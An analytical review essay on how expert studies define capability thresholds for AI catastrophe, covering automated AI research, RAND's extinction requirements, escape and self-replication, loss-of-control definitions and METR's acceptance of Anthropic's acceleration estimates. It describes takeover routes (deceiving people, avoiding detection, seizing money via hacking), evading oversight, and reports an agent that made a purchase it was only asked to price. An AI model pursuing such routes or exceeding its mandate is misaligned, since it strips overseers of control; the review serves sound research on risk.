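Five simulated experts running on the same model aren't independent, even if each is given a different profession. In a study on ransomware, estimates from experts on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after discussion. When the same simulated expert ran on two different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 after discussion. *Scalable Delphi* therefore recommends first-round answers and disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than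 the panel's final spread.

These weaknesses are worse when the estimates are about misalignment. Simulated experts, like human ones, can't be checked against past takeovers, because there haven't been any. Their training data also probably includes many of the published estimates that the June 2026 preprint used, so they might agree with human experts mostly because they memorized those estimates. A misaligned model could also have a reason to make AI sound safe.

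Simulated panels look more useful for testing questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, both models gave oddly low estimates of the size of a ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had included victims who pay nothing in the average, although the question was only about those who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A similar trial run could show that a phrase such as "sufficiently capable" has several readings before experts spend a month answering questions that use it.

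## Studies that let specialists name the required capabilities

In the misuse studies, researchers picked a test and experts judged what each score would mean for the risk. This helps only if the researchers picked the right test. Interviewers can instead ask specialists which capabilities matter, but the answers depend heavily on where the specialists start. Those who start from how companies build AI name skills such as programming. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, started from human extinction and ended up asking how an AI would keep running with nobody left to maintain it.

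### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed specialists about AI systems that do AI research. Such a system might build a better successor, which would then build a better one. If this process sped up and no longer needed people, it would be an intelligence explosion.

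The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven of the 25 had written papers on the subject, eight came from workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, some of them from a training program for AI safety researchers. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

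The researchers gave participants a loose definition of the systems in question: ones "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". An older definition required a system that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. The researchers loosened it to avoid steering participants towards a particular picture. But one participant could reasonably have thought that the coding assistants of 2025 already qualified, while another could have had a fully automated laboratory in mind.

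Twenty of the 25 people called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 transcripts, people feared that AI would improve faster than anyone could understand or regulate it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, and six worried that humans would lose their jobs or their relevance.

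Not all of the 20 therefore fear a misaligned AI. Someone could rank automated research first because it might let one company dominate everyone else, using AI that obeys the company perfectly. The fear of speeding up other risks is about when those risks arrive, not how capable AI must be to cause them.

### Stages and milestones

Seventeen participants expected roughly the same path, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages:

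- **Speedup.** AI makes every researcher faster, but progress still depends on people checking the work.
- **Collaboration.** AI handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction.
- **Full automation.** AI runs complete research cycles. A professor expected that people would then be the bottleneck and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

The boundary between the first two stages, speedup and collaboration, is unclear. One company researcher's example of speedup was an assistant that made coding five times as fast, and their example of collaboration was an assistant that worked at three to five times the researcher's own speed. So measuring how much faster people work wouldn't show which stage a company has reached.

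The interviewer also asked what people would expect to see along the way, or what would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. The individual suggestions were quite varied:

| Milestone | Who suggested it |
|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor |
| AI completes software projects that take a person 40 hours | Company researcher |
| AI trains a small language model with very little human help, even if it often fails | Nonprofit researcher |
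| AI invents a new training method and shows that it works on a fairly large model | PhD student |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas in areas it wasn't trained on | Researcher at a big technology company |
| AI's abilities become more even across subjects | Startup founder |
| AI does things in ways it couldn't explain to us even if it tried | Company researcher |
| Companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use | Forecasting researcher |

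Some of these are precise enough to estimate a date for. The researcher who suggested 40-hour projects assumed that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months, and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which comes to about 20 months, or spring 2027. The last row isn't a capability, since a company could hide a weak system or sell a strong one.

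People also disagree about what a milestone implies. The professor thought an AI that could write 10,000 correct lines of code could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic had considered almost the same achievement irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe. Both could be right, because the professor was talking about faster AI research and the skeptic about human survival.

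One company researcher came close to naming a threshold for self-improvement, a "bootstrapping level" that they thought depended on whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Once it can, research no longer has to wait for people to check the answers. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling which were good. If they are right, a programming test would not measure the ability that matters most.

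Even a system with good judgment might not set off an explosion. Participants in 11 interviews mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. A threshold defined only by skill would leave out how many chips are available for the AI's experiments.

### Companies and universities

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new breakthroughs. A PhD student doubted that language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

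Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss what came next. One student said that people who raise the subject in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the gap even if nobody changed their mind.

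Company researchers see AI systems before the public does, which should make them better judges of how close AI is to automating research. This early access helps less in judging what such an AI could do to the rest of the world, because that depends on things like the security of banks and power grids.

The groups were also very small. If most of the company researchers were recruited through personal contacts and most of the academics through workshops, the difference in recruitment could explain some of the divide.

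### The trouble with red lines

Field and colleagues asked participants about red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One existing proposal, from an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, is that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Companies have also set their own limits, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

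Participants disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher described the main one, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to mark. It is unclear, for instance, whether a ban on self-improvement would cover software that automatically makes code run faster. A limit on a benchmark score avoids that ambiguity, but a system might pass the benchmark and be harmless, or fail it and be dangerous.

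One former company researcher said that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A current company researcher thought that AI might well reach a threshold such as automated research and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another expected verification to be extremely difficult, and some participants thought that enforcement would need an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

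Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, such as rules requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated. Five people clearly stated this preference, often unprompted. Reporting is easier to agree on than a ban, but it postpones the choice of a threshold, because whoever reads the reports still has to decide when to act.

### What the earlier interviews add

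For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three of them, Ajeya Cotra, Evan Hubinger and David Krueger, emphasized that the point when AI can do AI research is a "critical threshold". This seems to support the 2026 findings, but Krueger also co-authored the 2026 study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Adam Gleave, another of the 17, thought the world was vulnerable enough that even without superintelligence, "an Adam-level AI system" could pose a serious risk to humanity if it could copy itself and run fairly cheaply. He asked the interviewer to imagine a thousand copies of one person working constantly, and noted that the team behind Stuxnet, a piece of sabotage software, probably had no more than 100 people. His threshold combines the skill of one able researcher with copying and low running costs, so a test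 that compared a single copy with a single expert would measure only the skill.

Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1%, but said that if one happened, the AI would probably be a military system. Such a system would already have access to military power, so it could skip the steps a chatbot would need to take to acquire it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, also argues that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level.

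The 17 participants weren't always answering the same question. The interviewer had defined human-level AI as a system that does roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Participants often called this a bad definition and answered a question they liked better. The questions also changed as the interviews went on. Seven participants at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight weren't necessarily undecided, because the interviewer didn't cover every topic with everyone.

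The counts from 2026 have the same weakness. Eight people mentioned coding as a milestone, which doesn't mean that the other 17 thought it unimportant. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep advanced systems increasingly for internal use. In their results, they report that half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, while a fifth expected public release and the rest gave mixed answers. The difference may come from how the researchers coded the transcripts. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted participants into categories for the charts. One researcher identified the themes alone, so nobody can say how far another reader would have agreed.

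Field and colleagues also mention two smaller interview studies on automated AI research, with eight and five researchers. The three studies include 38 people in total, but no single question was answered by all 38 because the smaller studies concentrated on bottlenecks and forecasts.

A second round would fix much of this with little extra work. The researchers could send the full list of milestones to all 25 participants and ask how much each milestone would change their view. This would build on what interviews do best, which is to find answers that nobody would have thought to put on a questionnaire.

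### Working backwards from extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set out to disprove its hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether it would be feasible for an AI to kill everyone.

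The team consisted of Vermeer, who is a scientist, plus an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer describes the three of them analyzing how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* called the work a wargame. He mentions no outside panel or survey, and he says the team doubted that forecasts of extinction would help policymakers much. The study is therefore the specialists' own analysis rather than expert elicitation in the strict sense. Readers have no independent answers to compare, so they have to judge the conclusions by the reasoning behind them.

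The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but it could not rule out extinction from engineered pandemics. It also concluded that extreme warming could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, though The Sociable quotes the report as saying that AI's role in this was unclear. Like the skeptics of 2023, Vermeer stresses how widely people are scattered, and he notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI trying to kill the survivors would have to keep operating long after society had collapsed.

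From these scenarios, the team drew four general requirements. The AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI would need all four to succeed. He thinks it plausible that somebody could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

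The objective is a matter of propensity, which the team had meant to leave out. It ended up on the list because the team thought each scenario took too much deliberate effort to happen by accident. The other three requirements are capabilities or conditions, but the list doesn't include how much of each an AI would need. Deception, for example, could mean fooling one engineer for an afternoon or every intelligence agency for ten years. Operating without people also depends on the world outside the AI. Even an extremely clever system would shut down if the power failed and there were no robots to repair the grid.

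### If the AI takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, but show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In 1940, Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. It concluded that the level of capability to worry about is the level needed to gain control, because an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

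The Dutch example shows that a takeover may need few deaths, but it may still need a lot of power. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch knew that more bombers could follow. An AI would need an equally convincing threat, or a way to win without one. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate the media, or break into banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people.

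RAND does not appear to have answered, but a commenter defended its narrow scope. The commenter thought the critics had unfairly shifted the question from extinction to loss of control, and should have named a concrete strategy the team had missed. The reply was that whoever controls a population can make some of its members act against the rest, as happened in many genocides, and that an AI in power would be in no hurry.

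The objection is a good one. An AI that already governed people would no longer have to hide, and it could order them to connect it to physical systems and build the robots that would eventually replace them. It could therefore meet three of RAND's four requirements after taking over. A government that waited to act until a system met all four might already have lost control. But the Observatory doesn't say how capable an AI must be to take control, so the main question remains open.

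In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two RAND experts said that AI was not currently an irreversible threat, and one of them pointed to how resilient humans have been. Two others thought that AI did threaten humanity's future and noted that extinction is not the only catastrophe it could cause.

### Escape and self-reproduction

Cotra's 2023–24 interview stressed AI research as a threshold. She later debated another possible threshold, an AI's ability to survive on its own, with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, which the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025. Cotra wanted to know how well training AI on games and code would transfer to "surviving in the wild, making money, and avoiding being shut down". Narayanan thought everyone should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself,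 and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult.

His reason was partly caution and partly a view about how societies build defenses. If weak models spread first, people can learn to deal with them and improve their defenses as models get stronger. If a safeguard prevents all escapes until it fails, the first model to escape might be very powerful, and nobody will have had practice dealing with escaped models. A threshold for escape could therefore do harm if it persuades people that they are safe below it.

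Cotra replied that this assumes defenders will keep up and that some clear warning will come before it is too late, and she doubted both. If many powerful AI systems are misaligned, they might work together against human control, so people couldn't rely on some of them to police the others.

She then asked him whether there is a level of capability that humanity would be better off not reaching, at least without protective measures that might take years. She believed there is. Narayanan said the answer depended on evidence that nobody has yet. For computer security, he would be convinced if attackers gained more than defenders as AI improved. To test this, he wanted to revive a contest, run by the US military's research agency until 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended against one another. His threshold would be the point at which the balance shifts from defenders to attackers,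 and no test of a single model could locate it.

He had a similar objection to "running a successful company" as a capability level, because success in business means having an edge over competitors, and an AI can't give anyone an edge if every competitor has a copy. Cotra accepted that the standard would keep rising, but pointed out that people working without AI might no longer be able to compete.

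Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreement on what to monitor. Cotra described a scenario in which AI companies' own systems had quickly risen to the level of team leader, made purchasing decisions and moved significant sums of money. Narayanan said that seeing this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He still expected the effects on the outside world to be gradual, while Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research and that everyone else would find out late.

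Leaders of AI companies have since made more alarming statements. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If that is right, Narayanan's cautious assumption was wise, but there may be very little time left for the gradual build-up of defenses he hoped for.

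### Software skill and physical reach

An AI might run an entire research program while controlling nothing outside its data center. It would have reached the last stage that the 2026 interviewees described, but would still lack the physical control that RAND's team considered necessary. A much less capable system that operates a country's power plants and military drones would have that kind of control without having reached that stage. Developers can test for research skill in a laboratory, but judging physical reach requires looking at what people have connected to the AI and how many useful robots exist.

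A company would naturally prefer the threshold it can test, which is sensible if research skill quickly leads to the other capabilities. Krueger said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that the world might go from looking fairly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy gradually over decades.

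These estimates matter more to the choice of threshold than the lists of capabilities. Suppose a government needs two years to secure its infrastructure and AI companies. If Krueger's or Cotra's timetable is right, it can't wait for signs of physical reach. If Narayanan's is right, it probably can, and acting as soon as AI automates research could mean giving up years of benefits for little extra safety. Neither RAND's team nor Field and colleagues estimated the length of the gap. An interviewer could ask for it in one question: "After AI first runs a whole research project unaided, how long until AI could keep its own data centers and power supply working without us?"

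## How definitions of capability levels shape the answers

Two experts could answer that question very differently just because one imagines a research project that takes a week and the other imagines one that takes three years. Most of the studies so far have had a similar problem, because they define capability levels in quite different terms:

| Capability level and study | Tasks | Compared with people | Works alone | Physical action | Propensity or deployment built in |
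|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hostile AI (2020 scenario survey) | Whatever world domination takes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Hostile goals |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Yes | Yes, taken literally | No |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid worker | Not stated | Probably some | No |
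| APS system (Carlsmith) | Some that bring power, such as hacking | Better than the best | Makes and carries out plans | Not required | No |
| "Powerful AI" (2023 adversarial collaboration) | Over 95% of economically relevant domains | Better at cognitive work | Not stated | No | No |
| Replication finding (2023 adversarial collaboration) | Copying itself, acquiring resources, evading shutdown | Not stated | Yes | Not required | Realistic test conditions |
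| Rapid progress (LEAP) | Research, software, office work, fiction, driving, housework | As good as the top people, or better, at most of them | Mostly | Yes | No, but limits the cost |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Not stated | No | No, but limits the cost |
| AI that does AI research (2025 interviews) | Helping to develop frontier models | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |
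| AI that could cause extinction (RAND) | Deceiving people, controlling physical systems, operating without maintenance | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Aim of extinction |
| Virology test result (biorisk survey) | One written test | Equal to the best of five expert teams | No, a person uses it | No | A human attacker |

Some of these differences hardly matter. An expert who worries about a machine that can do 95% of economic tasks will probably worry about one that can do 90%. Other differences make the results impossible to compare, even with generous assumptions.

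### Levels that have no order

A hypothetical specialist AI outperforms the best hackers, negotiators and military strategists, understands what it could gain from power over people, and can carry out its own plans for months. But it can't drive and is poor at most office jobs. A hypothetical generalist AI is slightly better than the average worker at 95% of paid tasks, but far from the best at any of them.

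The specialist meets only the definition of an APS system, and the generalist meets only the 2019 definition of human-level machine intelligence. Neither definition therefore marks a higher level of capability than the other, so they can't both be points on the capability axis of a single risk curve.

If both systems were misaligned, the specialist would probably be more dangerous. But it would count as less advanced in most of the surveys, because they define capability by how much paid work a machine can do.

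Real systems may not be this lopsided, since developers tend to improve many skills at once. But Bengio and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "jagged", with leading systems doing well at some very hard tasks and failing at easier ones.

Even when one definition seems to contain another, the risk estimates may not fit together. If every AGI is also an APS system, the Good Judgment panel's forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI given APS systems. Its 6% risk given AGI would then make the risk given APS systems at least 3%, but its overall answer implies only 1.25%. To reconcile these figures, the risk from APS systems that fall short of AGI would have to be minus 3.5%, which is impossible. The mismatch is probably due to the two questions having different time limits.

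Definitions that include bad intentions also make answers harder to compare. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of APS systems would be hostile and that 60% of the hostile ones would cause a catastrophe. She should answer 6% if asked about an APS system, but 60% if asked about a system that is hostile by definition, as in the 2020 scenario survey. Her beliefs are the same, but a reader can convert one answer into the other only if she has also given the 10%.

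Physical action is the hardest difference to correct for, because experts disagree about whether it matters. RAND's team thought an AI would need control over physical systems to cause extinction, whereas Vincent, in the adversarial collaboration, thought skill in hacking might be enough. If robots were added to the definition, someone who agrees with RAND would consider the system much more dangerous, while someone who agrees with Vincent would mainly expect it to arrive later.

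### What counts as losing control

The outcome also needs a definition. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how intelligent the AI has to be. Some writers suggest that the danger begins once AI is more intelligent than humans, while others refer explicitly to superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which is almost the same phrase as the 2020 survey's and equally vague.

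Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but the agent bought it. The EU's wording, read literally, covers this case because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, which would mean that AI passed the capability threshold for loss of control some time ago. Under the report's definition it hadn't, since the user could stop using the agent.

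Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant anything so minor, because the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole European market. They propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes limited harm that is easy to contain, such as the unwanted purchase. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as in the case of extinction. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a figure the US government uses to identify national emergencies.

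Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. Their estimated damage ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Two experts asked what capabilities "loss of control" requires could therefore be thinking of disasters whose damage differs by a factor of about 18,000.

### Lists without levels

Experts who agreed on the outcome could still disagree about which capabilities lead to it. The lack of consensus that Stix and colleagues found extends even to what makes up a single capability. For example, "autonomous replication and adaptation" roughly means surviving and spreading without human help, but researchers disagree about whether an AI must be able to copy itself for this to be dangerous. Google DeepMind researchers first put an AI's pretence of alignment in the same group as other kinds of deception and persuasion, but a year later they treated it as a separate area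 with its own subcategories.

There is also no agreed way to combine capabilities, and how they are combined can matter more than any single level. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to persuade people, copy itself and evade monitoring, and a regulator sets a threshold of 80% on a test of each skill. For simplicity, suppose also that the test scores equal the real chances of success and that the steps are independent. A system that scores 75% on all three tests passes no threshold but has a 42% chance of completing all three steps. A system that scores 85% on persuasion and 10% on the other two passes one threshold but has less than a 1% chance of completing all three.

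Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control:

- acting autonomously on plans;
- deception;
- theory of mind, or working out what people believe and want;
- situational awareness, or using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation.

They present this as a selection and don't assign a level to any item. Stix and colleagues note that the 2025 edition also listed offensive hacking and general research and development. The 2026 table leaves both out, although the surrounding text mentions hacking and AI research.

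In an October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues identified eight properties from published accounts of how AI could escape control. Five are also on Bengio and colleagues' list, under similar names: agency, strategic deception, situational awareness, persuasion and autonomous replication. The other three are self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task) and goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that matched the intended one only during training).

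These three extra properties describe what an AI tends to do or has learned to want, so they are propensities rather than capabilities. Uuk and colleagues say they focused mostly on capabilities but that the two are sometimes hard to separate.

The survey definitions in the table mostly describe how well an AI can do people's jobs, while these lists mostly describe how well it can get around the people in charge of it. An expert who forecasts when AI will outperform professionals hasn't necessarily said anything about when it will be able to evade oversight.

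### The same skill, found and not found

Uuk and colleagues used their list to grade 19 studies of AI models, making 25 assessments because some studies covered several properties. Three of the reviewers judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result was likely to hold in real use. They settled differences by majority vote. They then labeled the evidence for each property on a scale from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and aren't probabilities.

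Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was rated lower, as "speculative", because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. One found that models could copy themselves in a few integrated scenarios. The other tested many of the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Both teams studied "autonomous replication", but they broke it down differently.

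Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible". Eight months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that leading models were "starting to reliably demonstrate" instances of it. The two groups' definitions are close, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as evidence. A model that recognises a well-known test might understand its own situation, or it might just remember the test from its training data. Uuk and colleagues gave the second possibility a lot of weight. When they varied their scoring, stricter scoring changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

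The verdicts are also old in AI terms, since the newest models in the review date from mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues point out that one can infer little about more capable models from weak evidence about these. They also think responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

The review doesn't combine the eight verdicts into a probability of losing control, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together. It can therefore help someone decide which capabilities need better tests, but it sets no threshold for any of them.

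### A survey about thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts directly about thresholds. (Jonas Schuett had also worked on the 2020 scenario survey.) Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

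Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and firmly rejected leaving them to AI companies alone (−1.43).

Respondents were less sure how to choose the level. The most popular basis for a capability threshold was a threat model, meaning an account of how an AI's abilities could lead to harm (mean score 1.05). But respondents agreed just as strongly (1.06) that the lack of agreed threat models makes capability thresholds hard to set. Support was weaker for basing thresholds on studies of how much AI helps people (0.61) or on a maximum acceptable risk (0.54).

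None of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues named a capability level, so the survey could find agreement only about procedure. Respondents agreed that there should be several tiers of capability threshold (0.90), but they didn't have to say what an AI at any tier could do. The results therefore can't quite show that experts agree about procedure and disagree about levels.

Even the term "capability threshold" had two meanings. The survey defined it by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that others use it for capabilities alone and regard safeguards as the response once a model crosses the threshold.

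Suppose a model can break into power grids, but its developer has excellent protections against misuse. The model has crossed a threshold based on capabilities alone, but it may not have crossed one that also takes safeguards into account. An expert who says that "no current model exceeds the threshold" could therefore mean that the models are weak or that the safeguards are strong. Somebody who expects the safeguards to fail would be reassured only if the expert meant that the models are weak.

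In the survey, a "red line" meant a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Respondents supported pausing development more strongly when a model crosses a red line (1.27) than when it exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards (0.83). In both cases the company would have a model that it couldn't make acceptable, so the stronger wording of "red line" may account for some of the difference.

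### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

AI companies have had to commit to specific capability levels. Stix and colleagues quote two thresholds from 2025 for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Google DeepMind's required that people had already used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates.

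Anthropic's definition measures capability, while Google DeepMind's also depends on deployment. A model that could replace a junior researcher but that nobody used would meet Anthropic's definition but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's alone might be met by a tool that made senior researchers much faster but couldn't do a junior researcher's whole job.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also reported on acceleration, writing that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company was less confident in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was a factor of just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested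 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A value of 1.97 falls short of a threshold set at exactly two, but the difference is too small to matter to anyone deciding whether to prepare. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come well before the danger.

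On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes enough acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Counting expected acceleration makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waits for proof may have little time left to act. But it also means that a forecast by the company's own experts determines whether it has met the threshold. The respondents who raised conflicts of interest would be right to worry about this, though the bias could go either way. A company might want to avoid the restrictions that come with a threshold, or it might want to show investors how fast it is moving.

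### METR's estimate

Five days before the filing, METR had published its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't surprise them.

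The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. An analyst's choices could therefore put the estimate for Anthropic well below or well above a factor of two.

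The definition also has to specify whether to count all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. A company with a threshold of two could round 1.9 up and say it had met the threshold, or count only AI's contribution and say it was still well short.

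The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the findings may not apply to messier work. AP (2026) dropped this restriction and changed the period of comparison when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Outsiders can't easily settle any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

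### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff who used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including this survey.

METR (2026) thought the survey was little help in judging the risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

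METR also criticized the definition behind the argument. The report was about AI automating research completely, and METR pointed out that AI could speed research up dangerously before that. A model can make a company's research much faster without being able to replace its researchers, so a company that asks only about replacement may miss the acceleration.

Other surveys have asked staff to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. An earlier Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, gave a median self-reported speed-up of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3, according to a forum post by wunan. The reported figure for the later Mythos model was about 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It urges Anthropic, if the company doesn't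 find such surveys meaningful, to say so or leave them out.

METR had the same trouble with its survey of AI users. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. If knowing about one bias is enough to lower people's answers, the answers probably aren't very reliable measurements.

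Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must then have more than doubled each researcher's total output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before and the code isn't wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

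Even a perfect measure of researchers' output wouldn't show whether progress had doubled, because AI research also depends on computing power. In a simple model with computing power held fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 0.5, staff who are 4 times as productive make progress 2 times as fast (4^0.5 = 2). If it is 0.3, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. Whether the same survey answer meets the threshold of two therefore depends on the exponent, which the company can't determine from the staff's answers.

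## Who is asked, and how far the groups agree

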